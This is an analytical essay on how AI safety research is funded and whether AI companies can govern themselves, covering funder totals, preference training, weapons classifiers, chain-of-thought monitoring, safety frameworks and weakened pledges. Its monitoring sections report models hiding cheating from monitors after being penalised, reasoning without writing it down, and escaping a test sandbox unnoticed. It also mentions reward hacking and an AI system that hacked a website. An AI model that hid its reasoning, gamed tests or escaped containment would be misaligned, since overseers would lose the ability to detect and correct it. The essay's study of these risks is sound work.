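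Donors can support ideas that most experts think strange, because they don't have to persuade a legislature or a peer-review panel. MIRI relied on donations for two decades, and in its early years hardly any university would have hired someone to study its subject. A current example is the Corrigibility Research Fund, which pays for work on AI that accepts correction and doesn't resist being switched off. Its first round gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants.

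The last step in the argument is that the field is small compared with the industry it is trying to make safe, so an extra dollar should achieve more than it would in a mature science. This claim depends on how much funding the field has, and it was easier to defend in 2025 than it is now.

### Who pays, and how much

Manifund, which also runs a grantmaking platform, collects what donors have published and fills the gaps with estimates. Its figures for AI safety include policy work and training as well as research.

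| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $45 million |
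| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15 million | $40 million |
| Five smaller funders | $17 million | $53 million |

The rows add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Both totals count some money twice, because some of these funders give through one another.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, mainly spends the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It puts its 2025 funding for technical AI safety, security and building up the field at $351 million. Its $1 billion budget for 2026 covers catastrophic risks in general, so some of it will go to dangers other than AI. By the autumn, its public database listed about $287 million of grants for the year from the two funds that Manifund counts. The database leaves out some of the largest grants, including $160 million to an organisation called Resolution and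 more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June 2026 that it was completing more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience". The term covers model safety as well as biological and cyber defence and the effects of AI on young people. The foundation had not published a list of the grants by 1 November.

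AI companies also employ their own safety researchers, whose salaries and computing time are not in the table. The companies rarely publish what these teams cost. Michael Dickens, who reviewed the field for the think tank Rethink Priorities, describes this spending as significant but gives no figure. Companies disclose more about their gifts to outside researchers. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised computing time, which it valued at $250 million over five years, to British researchers working on the safety and security of AI agents. The AI Safety Fund, which AI developers and philanthropies set up in late 2023, was much smaller. It had just over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, and now seems to be closing down.

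Spending on AI capability far exceeds the donations in the table. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included $500 billion in deals for computing power among his complaints about Anthropic, and that Amodei replied that such deals are ordinary business. Even if Anthropic spread that sum over ten years, it would pay about 27 times as much each year for computing as all the donors in the table expect to give in 2026. Some of the computing will be used for safety work, but the gap is so wide that this hardly affects the comparison.

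Much more money may be coming. When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, Fortune reported that the company's seven co-founders had each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Every $10 billion their shares are worth would yield $8 billion in donations, more than four times what the donors in the table expect to give this year. AI safety will have to compete with other causes for this money. Anthropic has also contributed 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

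Small projects are still short of money. When grantmaking.ai, a new programme, gave away $1 million in the summer of 2026, reviewers endorsed 91 of its 581 applications, but the money paid for only 33 projects, at an average of about $30,000. For large grants, the shortage seems to be of organisations able to spend the money well. In September, Coefficient invited founders to start new AI safety groups, with funding that could begin at $200,000 and grow past $200 million. Established groups are growing too. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025, from backers including Coefficient and Schmidt Sciences (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). The claim that added money achieves a lot therefore still holds for small grants to new people, but a donor with $100 million may find it hard to spend it quickly without funding weaker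 projects.

### Training on human preferences

Three methods show what the money has bought. Companies use all of them, and researchers have measured what each does.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as a way to address a problem in alignment. People often can't write down exactly what they want, but they recognise it when they see it. People compare two of a model's answers and pick the better one. A second model learns from thousands of these choices to predict which answer a person would prefer. Developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly.

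In 2017, researchers at Google's DeepMind and OpenAI, then a donor-funded nonprofit, published a method for training AI systems with human feedback. They used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons, without defining a backflip. In 2022 OpenAI applied it to language models. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. In tasks where a model was meant to rely only on the text it was given, the models trained this way made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek later used versions of the method, which supports the claim that published work is used in other countries.

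The weakness of training AI on human feedback is that it rewards whatever people approve of. A person who can't tell a correct proof from a convincing but wrong one will sometimes reward the wrong one, and this happens more often as the work gets harder to check.

### Filters against weapons

Companies also use classifiers, small AI models that read a conversation and block it if it contains forbidden content. In the version that Anthropic published in early 2025, the developers write a list of what is and isn't allowed, such as explaining how a vaccine works but not how to make a virus more infectious. A language model turns the list into many thousands of example conversations, including attempts to disguise a forbidden request, and the developers train the classifiers on these. One classifier checks what the user asks and another checks the answer as the model writes it.

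Anthropic tested this version of its classifiers on 10,000 artificial attempts to trick its model. The classifiers cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased computing by about a quarter and led to refusals of a few more harmless requests per thousand.

Outside testing also suggests that safeguards are improving. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a single technique that gets past a model's safety rules in general. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), a British government announcement, reports that the time they needed rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, about a 40-fold increase. That figure reflects all of a model's safeguards, not only classifiers. The testers still broke every system,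 and protection varied between companies.

A classifier that takes an expert a few hours to bypass may stop an impulsive amateur, but it won't stop a determined group, and it does nothing when it is off. Anthropic first released models with these classifiers in May 2025, but for the next eleven months the classifiers did not run on its contractors' conversations, about 133 million in all, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic disclosed this itself. It was an operational failure that a better classifier wouldn't have prevented.

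### Reading a model's reasoning

Since late 2024, the strongest models have written out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers introduced this to make models more capable, but it also lets safety researchers read the reasoning. A second AI model, called the monitor, reads the first model's reasoning and checks its actions. If it finds a problem, such as a plan to cheat, it raises an alarm or stops the first model.

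In 2025, OpenAI tested whether reading a model's reasoning helps to detect cheating, using a model that had learned to pass programming tests without solving the problem. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of certain cheats, while one that also read the reasoning caught 95%. The researchers then penalised the model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model kept cheating but often stopped mentioning it in its reasoning, so this kind of training can destroy the evidence that monitors rely on.

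In July 2025, a large group of researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits recommended investing in monitoring models' chains of thought, but warned that the method might not last. Their paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025), asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that the company's own and other frontier models still had little control over what their reasoning showed, which made it hard for them to hide a plan.

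### Why the monitors are losing ground

In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at AISI tracked the conditions that make monitoring work across the models the institute tests before release. By December, they had found that many of these conditions were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) on tests in which AISI asked models to solve mathematics problems without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model could only solve problems that would take about six. Monitoring what a model writes reveals less when the model can work out more silently. Recent models were also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to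 do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this without being told to.

In another test, researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what an AI can reach. The monitor saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, succeeded without setting off the alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated steps. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, so the result is evidence of what the model can do rather than what it would do uninstructed, but a model that tried to escape uninstructed would have the same ability.

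Monitoring depends on models needing to write down their reasoning, a limitation that developers are working hard to remove. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low, Che and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI, found that models which predict text better also reason better without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning, and training on text that other models wrote, can give a model more control over what it does write. They expect models to become harder to monitor in this way as companies build more intelligent ones. AISI thinks monitoring is still useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself, and other methods can't yet fully replace readable reasoning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers understand their limits poorly.

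### How much safety the research has bought

The best test of this research is whether it can show that a frontier model is safe, and why. In August 2026 Anthropic published a *Risk Report* that put the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment at "low", up from "very low" in February. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument for METR, a donor-funded nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

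This complicates the case for research, because safety that depends on a model being weak will not last as models improve. Anthropic itself considers severe hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour very unlikely, but it thinks its precautions would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such a model existed.

METR based its October review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described the work as relatively lightweight. METR had far more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which appeared two weeks later and covered AI systems doing AI research. METR again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

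Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models were "pretty well aligned", but was very worried about future ones. In the year since, AI agents have misbehaved in several incidents, including one in AISI's own testing. AISI concluded from this in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers can't yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended, which makes oversight more important.

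Privately funded research has a much better record on misuse than on loss of control. Researchers can measure how long it takes to get past a filter, and that time has increased. They can't yet measure whether a model would act against its developers once it was capable enough to succeed, and one of their best methods for finding out is becoming less effective. Supporters can fairly argue that this is why the field needs more money, though sceptics can reply that its budgets have grown rapidly and capabilities have still advanced faster.

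### When safety research makes AI more powerful

Capability spillover occurs when research meant to make AI safer also makes it more powerful. The standard example is training on human preferences, which turned language models that only continued a text into assistants that followed instructions. This made ChatGPT possible, and its success drew investors and rival companies into the race to develop AI.

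Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), replied in 2023 that companies would soon have found something similar because they badly needed a way to make their models useful. On this view, the research brought products forward only a little and gave alignment researchers an early start on harder problems. Critics can accept this about RLHF and still worry about the combined effect of many such contributions. The question is hard to settle because nobody can observe what would have happened without the research.

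Suppose a discovery lowers the chance that the first superhuman AI causes a catastrophe from 20% to 18%, but also makes that AI arrive a year earlier. If other researchers would have lowered the chance to 17% in that year, the discovery did harm. A donor can reduce this danger by favoring work that companies would not do anyway and that would not help anyone build a stronger model. Filters that block help with weapons meet both criteria fairly well, because they make a model less helpful to some users without making it more capable.

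Companies will voluntarily adopt a safety method that also improves the product, but they have little reason to pay for one that only makes it safer. The research that spreads most easily without regulation is therefore often the research with the most spillover. This weakens the case for relying on published methods instead of legislation.

### Safety tests that measure something else

Donors also need to know whether the work they fund is succeeding, but for years many safety tests partly measured intelligence. For the 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues, mostly at the Center for AI Safety, gave dozens of models ordinary capability tests, on subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge. They combined each model's results into a single capability score, then checked how closely results on safety benchmarks followed that score.

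Scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked models' general capability. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the correlation was about 0.8, where 1 would mean that the two ranked the models identically. A company could therefore train a larger model, do nothing about honesty, and announce progress on truthfulness, which the researchers called safetywashing. Other benchmarks, including some on social bias and resistance to jailbreaks, had little to do with general capability. On tests of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were less safe because they knew more. The researchers recommended that safety research concentrate on properties that don't improve automatically with capability.

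Their results describe models that are now several generations old, but the problem persists in a different form. Cotra notes that companies report good results on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Companies can also choose not to report results. According to *The perilous state of frontier AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that frontier developers regularly publish capability results but report no results on most safety benchmarks.

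AISI's recent measurements are better in this respect. Its monitoring results get worse as models become more capable, so the monitoring tests can't simply be capability tests. The jailbreak times it measured differ between companies, which suggests that they depend partly on how much work each company has done on safeguards. A regulator would want tests on which a capable model can score badly, and such tests may be among the most useful things that research can offer legislation.

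### Whose research gets done

Coefficient Giving supplied about 70% of the 2025 money in Manifund's list. Moskovitz also paid $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main round in 2026, and joined the donors behind Lightcone Commons. Private money can support unpopular ideas, but in practice an idea has to appeal to a few people. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant to the researcher John Wentworth because of public statements it found objectionable. The organisation that runs its grant rounds also says it does not want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. These choices are understandable, but donors who make them are not indifferent to opinion.

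Donors with a stake in AI companies have a more obvious conflict of interest. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on the value of OpenAI, and the Anthropic founders' future gifts will come from Anthropic shares. These donors may sincerely prefer research on how to make AI products safer to research on whether companies should build them. Critics have long said the same of industries that fund science. However, a financial stake does not show that these donors would suppress an unwelcome finding.

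Some funders have taken precautions against conflicts of interest. Coefficient announced in October that it and Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, will by default give the shares from their investments in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. The aim is to keep Coefficient's policy grants independent of any financial interest in the companies they affect. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Such rules will be harder to keep as more of the world's large fortunes come from AI.

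Control over information can matter as much as money. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review and to redact any part of it, but made no redactions. After seeing Anthropic's comments, METR changed only minor wording and some points of method, and none of its conclusions. Most companies would be uncomfortable publishing the resulting review. Still, an evaluator that needs a company's permission to publish knows that the company may not let it write another report after a harsh one.

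### Methods that companies leave unused

Dickens objects that research reduces risk only when companies or governments adopt its recommendations. He estimates that putting safety ideas into practice gets less than a tenth as much funding as research does, and he would rather fund advocacy.

Companies adopt the methods they have an incentive to use. They adopted preference training because customers liked the result, and monitoring was easy to add because the written reasoning already existed. Classifiers used computing time and annoyed some users, but companies had reason to run them because a company that helped a terrorist would suffer badly itself. The incentive to keep reasoning readable may soon be weaker, since a developer might have to give up a more powerful design that reasons without words. Its rivals would then gain by using that design, and research alone can remedy that only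 by making the readable design just as good.

Research can sometimes change what companies do in other ways. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot, funded by METR's donors, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk from the AI agents they use internally. Until then, assessments usually covered a single model when a company released it. In its *June 2026 progress report*, METR told its supporters that regular assessments of a whole company looked much more promising for risks from misalignment. No law required the four competitors to take part, and any of them could refuse next time.

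### Private money or public money

The arguments so far favour research, and a government could pay for it. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, makes the fullest case for this in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* (2024). He objects to governments regulating before they investigate. He proposes a cycle in which researchers study the risks of a technology, advisers turn the findings into recommendations, and lawmakers act on them and fund research into whatever remains unclear.

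Frazier's model is car safety. Insurers and governments collect accident reports, which engineers use to design crash tests. Regulators then raise the standards, and the next cars face harder tests. For decades before this system existed, lawmakers had to work from accident reports that often didn't say why people had died. Frazier argues that a dangerous technology will eventually be regulated whether or not anyone has studied it, because the public will demand regulation after an accident. Good research is not inevitable in the same way, so it needs deliberate support.

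He argues that research into risks generally depends on public money, because it offers no return to an investor. It also needs experts, and independence from politicians and industry. A single country can't easily supply enough data, computing power and skilled people, so he wants an international body. He considers two models. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, gathers scientists in one place around shared machines, but he thinks the circumstances that produced it would be hard to repeat. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) asks experts at fixed intervals to agree on what is known. He prefers this model because it costs less and suits a field whose researchers are scattered.

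Since 2024, AI safety has turned out to be an exception to the rule that risk research depends on the state, because donors with no hope of profit now expect to give it well over a billion dollars a year. Even crash testing, the best example offered for that rule, is partly private. Insurers own the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which runs many of the American tests, and they fund it because safer cars mean fewer claims. AI has no comparable group of companies that lose money whenever somebody else's model causes harm, although strong liability laws could create one.

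An IPCC for AI would also leave most of the problem unsolved. Such a panel summarises other people's research, and if its assessments took years, they would describe models that companies had already replaced. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio leads with experts from many countries, already does similar work more quickly. Governments can learn from it that they lack a reliable test for misalignment, but developing one requires new research.

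Dean Ball, then at the Hoover Institution, gave a different reason for public funding in *The case for federally funded AI research*, published in The Hill. Ball thought it was too early for prescriptive laws and worried that the best research had moved into a few companies, which had reasons to keep it secret. Academics lacked computing power more than grants, so Ball wanted the government to build AI computing centres and require users to publish their results. Nvidia's gift shows that a company can also supply computing power, though the chipmaker has no obligation to do so again.

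Private donors have so far been quicker than governments and often more generous. In 2024 the British government announced £8.5 million for research on AI safety, less than Coefficient now spends in a fortnight. AI Forge, an American programme run by two federal science agencies with CAISI, offers universities about $1.5 million per project for a year. But governments could easily overtake the donors. In 2024 a group of senators proposed that the United States spend at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation. One-twentieth of that would nearly match the total that the donors in Manifund's list expect to give in 2026.

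Unlike private donors, governments can share secrets about weapons with the people testing a model, and they can make access to models compulsory. AISI's tests before release have depended mostly on companies' cooperation, but companies want to stay on good terms with a state institute, which puts it in a stronger position than a charity that needs their goodwill. AISI also doesn't have to raise its budget from people who own shares in AI companies. But ministers can change its priorities or close it.

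Public and private money already mix. AISI's Alignment Project has over £27 million for outside researchers, from backers that include the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. A public body runs the programme while companies and donors help to pay for it, which weakens any one backer's influence over the results. This arrangement would work less well if the companies' share became so large that the institute could not afford to lose it.

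## The case for self-governance by AI companies

AI companies already decide how to test most frontier models, which safeguards to add and when to release them. The United States has no federal law on frontier AI, and California's law mainly holds companies to rules they wrote themselves. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six ways of governing AI. He described companies' voluntary commitments as the one that operates for the most capable systems, and the weakest in design.

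Supporters of self-governance argue that companies know their own models better than outsiders do. A developer's staff know how they trained a model and where it fails, and they can work with it for months before outsiders see it. In 2026 Anthropic found that its Mythos model could discover thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them, sometimes for less than $50 a run. Anthropic held the model back, although no law required it to. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes Mythos as one of the systems that companies themselves judged too consequential to release without tight restrictions.

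Companies can also act quickly. If testers find a new way past a filter, the developer can retrain the filter that week, while most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it passed. A company can drop a bad rule just as fast, whereas a legislature may leave a bad statute in place for years.

The most ambitious argument is that one careful company can improve the others. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". If customers prefer a safer product and researchers prefer a safer employer, rivals have to copy the company that offers both. In the earlier example of two companies competing for $100 billion, each gained about $30 billion by skipping its safety tests, whatever the other did. Both would test without a law if the rewards from customers and staff exceeded that amount. That is a lot to expect from customers, who care more about failures that affect them than about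 harm to strangers. Researchers may care more about strangers, and losing a few of the best can seriously harm a company.

There is some evidence of this kind of copying. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul, other companies then promised to write their own. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies that had written one and six that had promised to but had not.

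A company may know about a danger and still not act on it. At OpenAI, the staff who understood a security problem did not set the schedule. The New York Times reported in September 2026 that the company had ignored staff concerns about security for months before one of its AI systems hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a set of if-then rules. The company describes a disaster it wants to prevent and works out which ability would let a model cause or contribute to it. It then sets a threshold for that ability, chooses tests that would show when a model has reached it, and lists the safeguards such a model must have. If the safeguards aren't ready, a strict framework requires the company to stop developing or releasing the model until they are.

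Suppose a company worries that its model could help a novice make a known pathogen. It could ask two groups of novices to plan the work, one with the model and one with only a search engine. If the group with the model did much better, the model would have crossed the threshold. The company would then have to add filters that withstand a set number of hours of expert attack, and secure the model's weights against theft by a criminal group.

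Anthropic applied a rule of this kind in May 2025. It could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached its threshold for helping people with some scientific training to make weapons, so it released the model with stricter safeguards, including the classifiers described above. The framework worked as its supporters would hope, since the company accepted the burden of these safeguards without waiting for proof that the model had reached the threshold.

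Companies also have discretion at each step. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company should begin by stating how much risk it will accept, for example as a probability of a given number of deaths. Without such a figure, outsiders can't tell whether a threshold is too high. None of the twelve companies defines its risk tolerance in terms an outsider could check, and most rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". Ten have reasonably clear procedures for deciding whether to go ahead, but the executives who make the final decision are usually also responsible for revenue. At OpenAI, for instance, an internal safety group advises the leadership, which can decide without it.

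AI companies' safety frameworks are weakest on loss of control. A company can promise filters and better security against misuse, but for a model that might deceive its developers, most frameworks describe research the company intends to do. A stricter rule would not help much here, because nobody yet knows which safeguard it should require.

### What the companies promised in 2026

In June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary testing scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities. A developer can give government evaluators access for up to 30 days before sharing a model with other trusted partners. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) stresses that the order gives officials no power to block a release. That same month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 within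 days of its public release. Companies that volunteer for tests therefore know that the government has other ways to stop them, so their cooperation is weaker evidence for pure self-governance.

At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. They promised internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, staff with enough authority to oversee those controls, independent audits, and review by an independent committee of the board. Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement.

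The accord had no dates until December, when the White House published a timetable. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the deadlines, which apply to each of the six companies. (The December list names SpaceX in place of xAI.)

| What each company will do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up a group of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
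| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for its technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for these controls | January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check whether it is complying | January 2027 |

So each company hires its auditor a month before it must have any standards for the auditor to check, and it writes those standards itself. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. Rost uses a common test, under which an organisation is accountable if outsiders can see what it does, it must justify itself to a competent body, and that body can impose consequences. The accord may help outsiders see what a company does, but it relies on the company's own board to demand justification and impose consequences.

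Embedded evaluators go further, because they let outsiders watch a company at work rather than judge only what it hands over. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them, as it could METR's October review. OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. They publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Supporters can cite this as an example of the race to the top, since a leading rival adopted a similar measure within about a month.

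When METR reported in November on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, because a detailed account of what speeds up AI research would be useful to anyone doing it. But readers have to trust METR's central estimate without seeing most of this evidence, although they know that it exists and that Anthropic withheld it.

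Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. According to The Next Web, they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Sharing alerts could still be useful, since a fault in one company's agents may also exist in another's.

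On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. No company would pass a limit without showing adequate safeguards, and the limits would rise over time. They suggested setting the limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so a lower number is better. Perplexity takes little compute to measure. It may also be relevant to safety, because OpenAI found a link between better prediction and unwritten reasoning.

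Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected such a limit to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can improve a model's performance without improving its prediction of ordinary text. More reinforcement learning could also make models harder to monitor. The exchange shows how quickly self-governance can move, with a proposal, data and a technical objection within a week, though it has not yet produced an agreement.

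### How companies have kept earlier promises

The best-documented test of whether AI companies keep voluntary commitments concerns an earlier agreement with the White House. In 2023, fifteen companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration on testing, security and openness, and Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find faults. Two researchers independently answered each question for each company, using only material the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

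The sixteen companies scored 53% on average, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. They did best where openness also helped them. For example, all sixteen reported what their models could do, which also advertises the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share private information with the government. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights from theft, and none earned full marks.

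These scores probably understate what some companies did, because the researchers counted silence as failure and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security. Other scores are too generous. A company that made no images or audio could earn full marks for labelling them. The study also can't show how much the promises changed companies' behaviour, since a company may have planned the same tests anyway. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, averaged 74%, against 41% for the rest. This could reflect pressure from peers, but the members are also mostly large companies with more staff to write reports.

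Stelling and colleagues examined what companies promise rather than what they do, scoring the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The researchers admit that the standard is aspirational for such a young field, but a framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would still score 54%, three times the median. If the race to the top worked well, companies would have copied more of these answers, especially on governance, where the methods are old and well known. Eight of the twelve scored zero on the criterion of having an executive in charge of risk.

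The Future of Life Institute's index covers conduct as well as documents. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five companies answered. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ on its plans for keeping control of very advanced AI.

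The institute campaigns for stricter rules, and some of its indicators reward agreement with it. Companies gain credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement against building superintelligence. The reviewers also choose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. The ranking is therefore more useful than the exact grades, and it broadly matches the other two studies.

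| Company | White House promises kept, to end of 2024 | Strength of safety framework, 2025 | Safety index, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

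The columns use different scales, so a lower score further to the right doesn't mean that a company got worse. The same two or three companies lead in every column, and others score far lower. Those low scores matter at least as much as the high ones when a single careless company could cause the danger.

Mistral's last place is also some evidence against legislation, because the company is based in the European Union, which has the strictest AI law in the West. But the institute finished collecting evidence two months before the European Commission could fine anyone, so its next edition will be a better test.

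### Promises that companies weakened

Companies can revise their frameworks whenever they like, and several have weakened their commitments this way. xAI's draft of February 2025 committed it to have outsiders test its safeguards. The final version, published that August, said only that xAI "may" give outside testers certain documents, and it dropped the draft's specific ability thresholds. In July, xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's threshold for hacking. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes.

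Google DeepMind's second framework set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, giving a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The third referred only to a substantial acceleration over "historical rates". It also removed the names of the councils that would review decisions, and let the company consider how much a model adds to the risk competitors' models already pose. Google DeepMind did widen the framework to cover manipulation and misalignment, but it didn't clearly explain the changes that weakened it.

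Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The reasoning is that one company's restraint prevents little harm once the same ability is available elsewhere.

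Anthropic made the most important reversal. Its original framework committed it to pause if it could not make a model safe enough, even if no other company paused. The third version, in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also promised regular risk reports, which METR has since been able to criticise.

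By mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause alone. One of the institute's reviewers, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, said companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement. In June, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped together under terms everyone could verify.

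Clauses about competitors are understandable, and the Frontier Model Forum has warned that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage. But if each company measures its risk against the others, one company that lowers its standards lets the rest do the same, so the copying that was supposed to raise standards can also lower them. Anthropic has the strongest record of trying to do without legislation, yet its explanation for dropping its pledge is, in effect, the race argument for legislation.

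Companies sometimes keep promises that cost them money. In 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. Anthropic refused because of its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. One possible reason that commitment survived and the pause did not is that less was at stake. A company can recover from losing a customer, but it could lose its place at the frontier during a long pause.

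### When voluntary commitments work better than regulation

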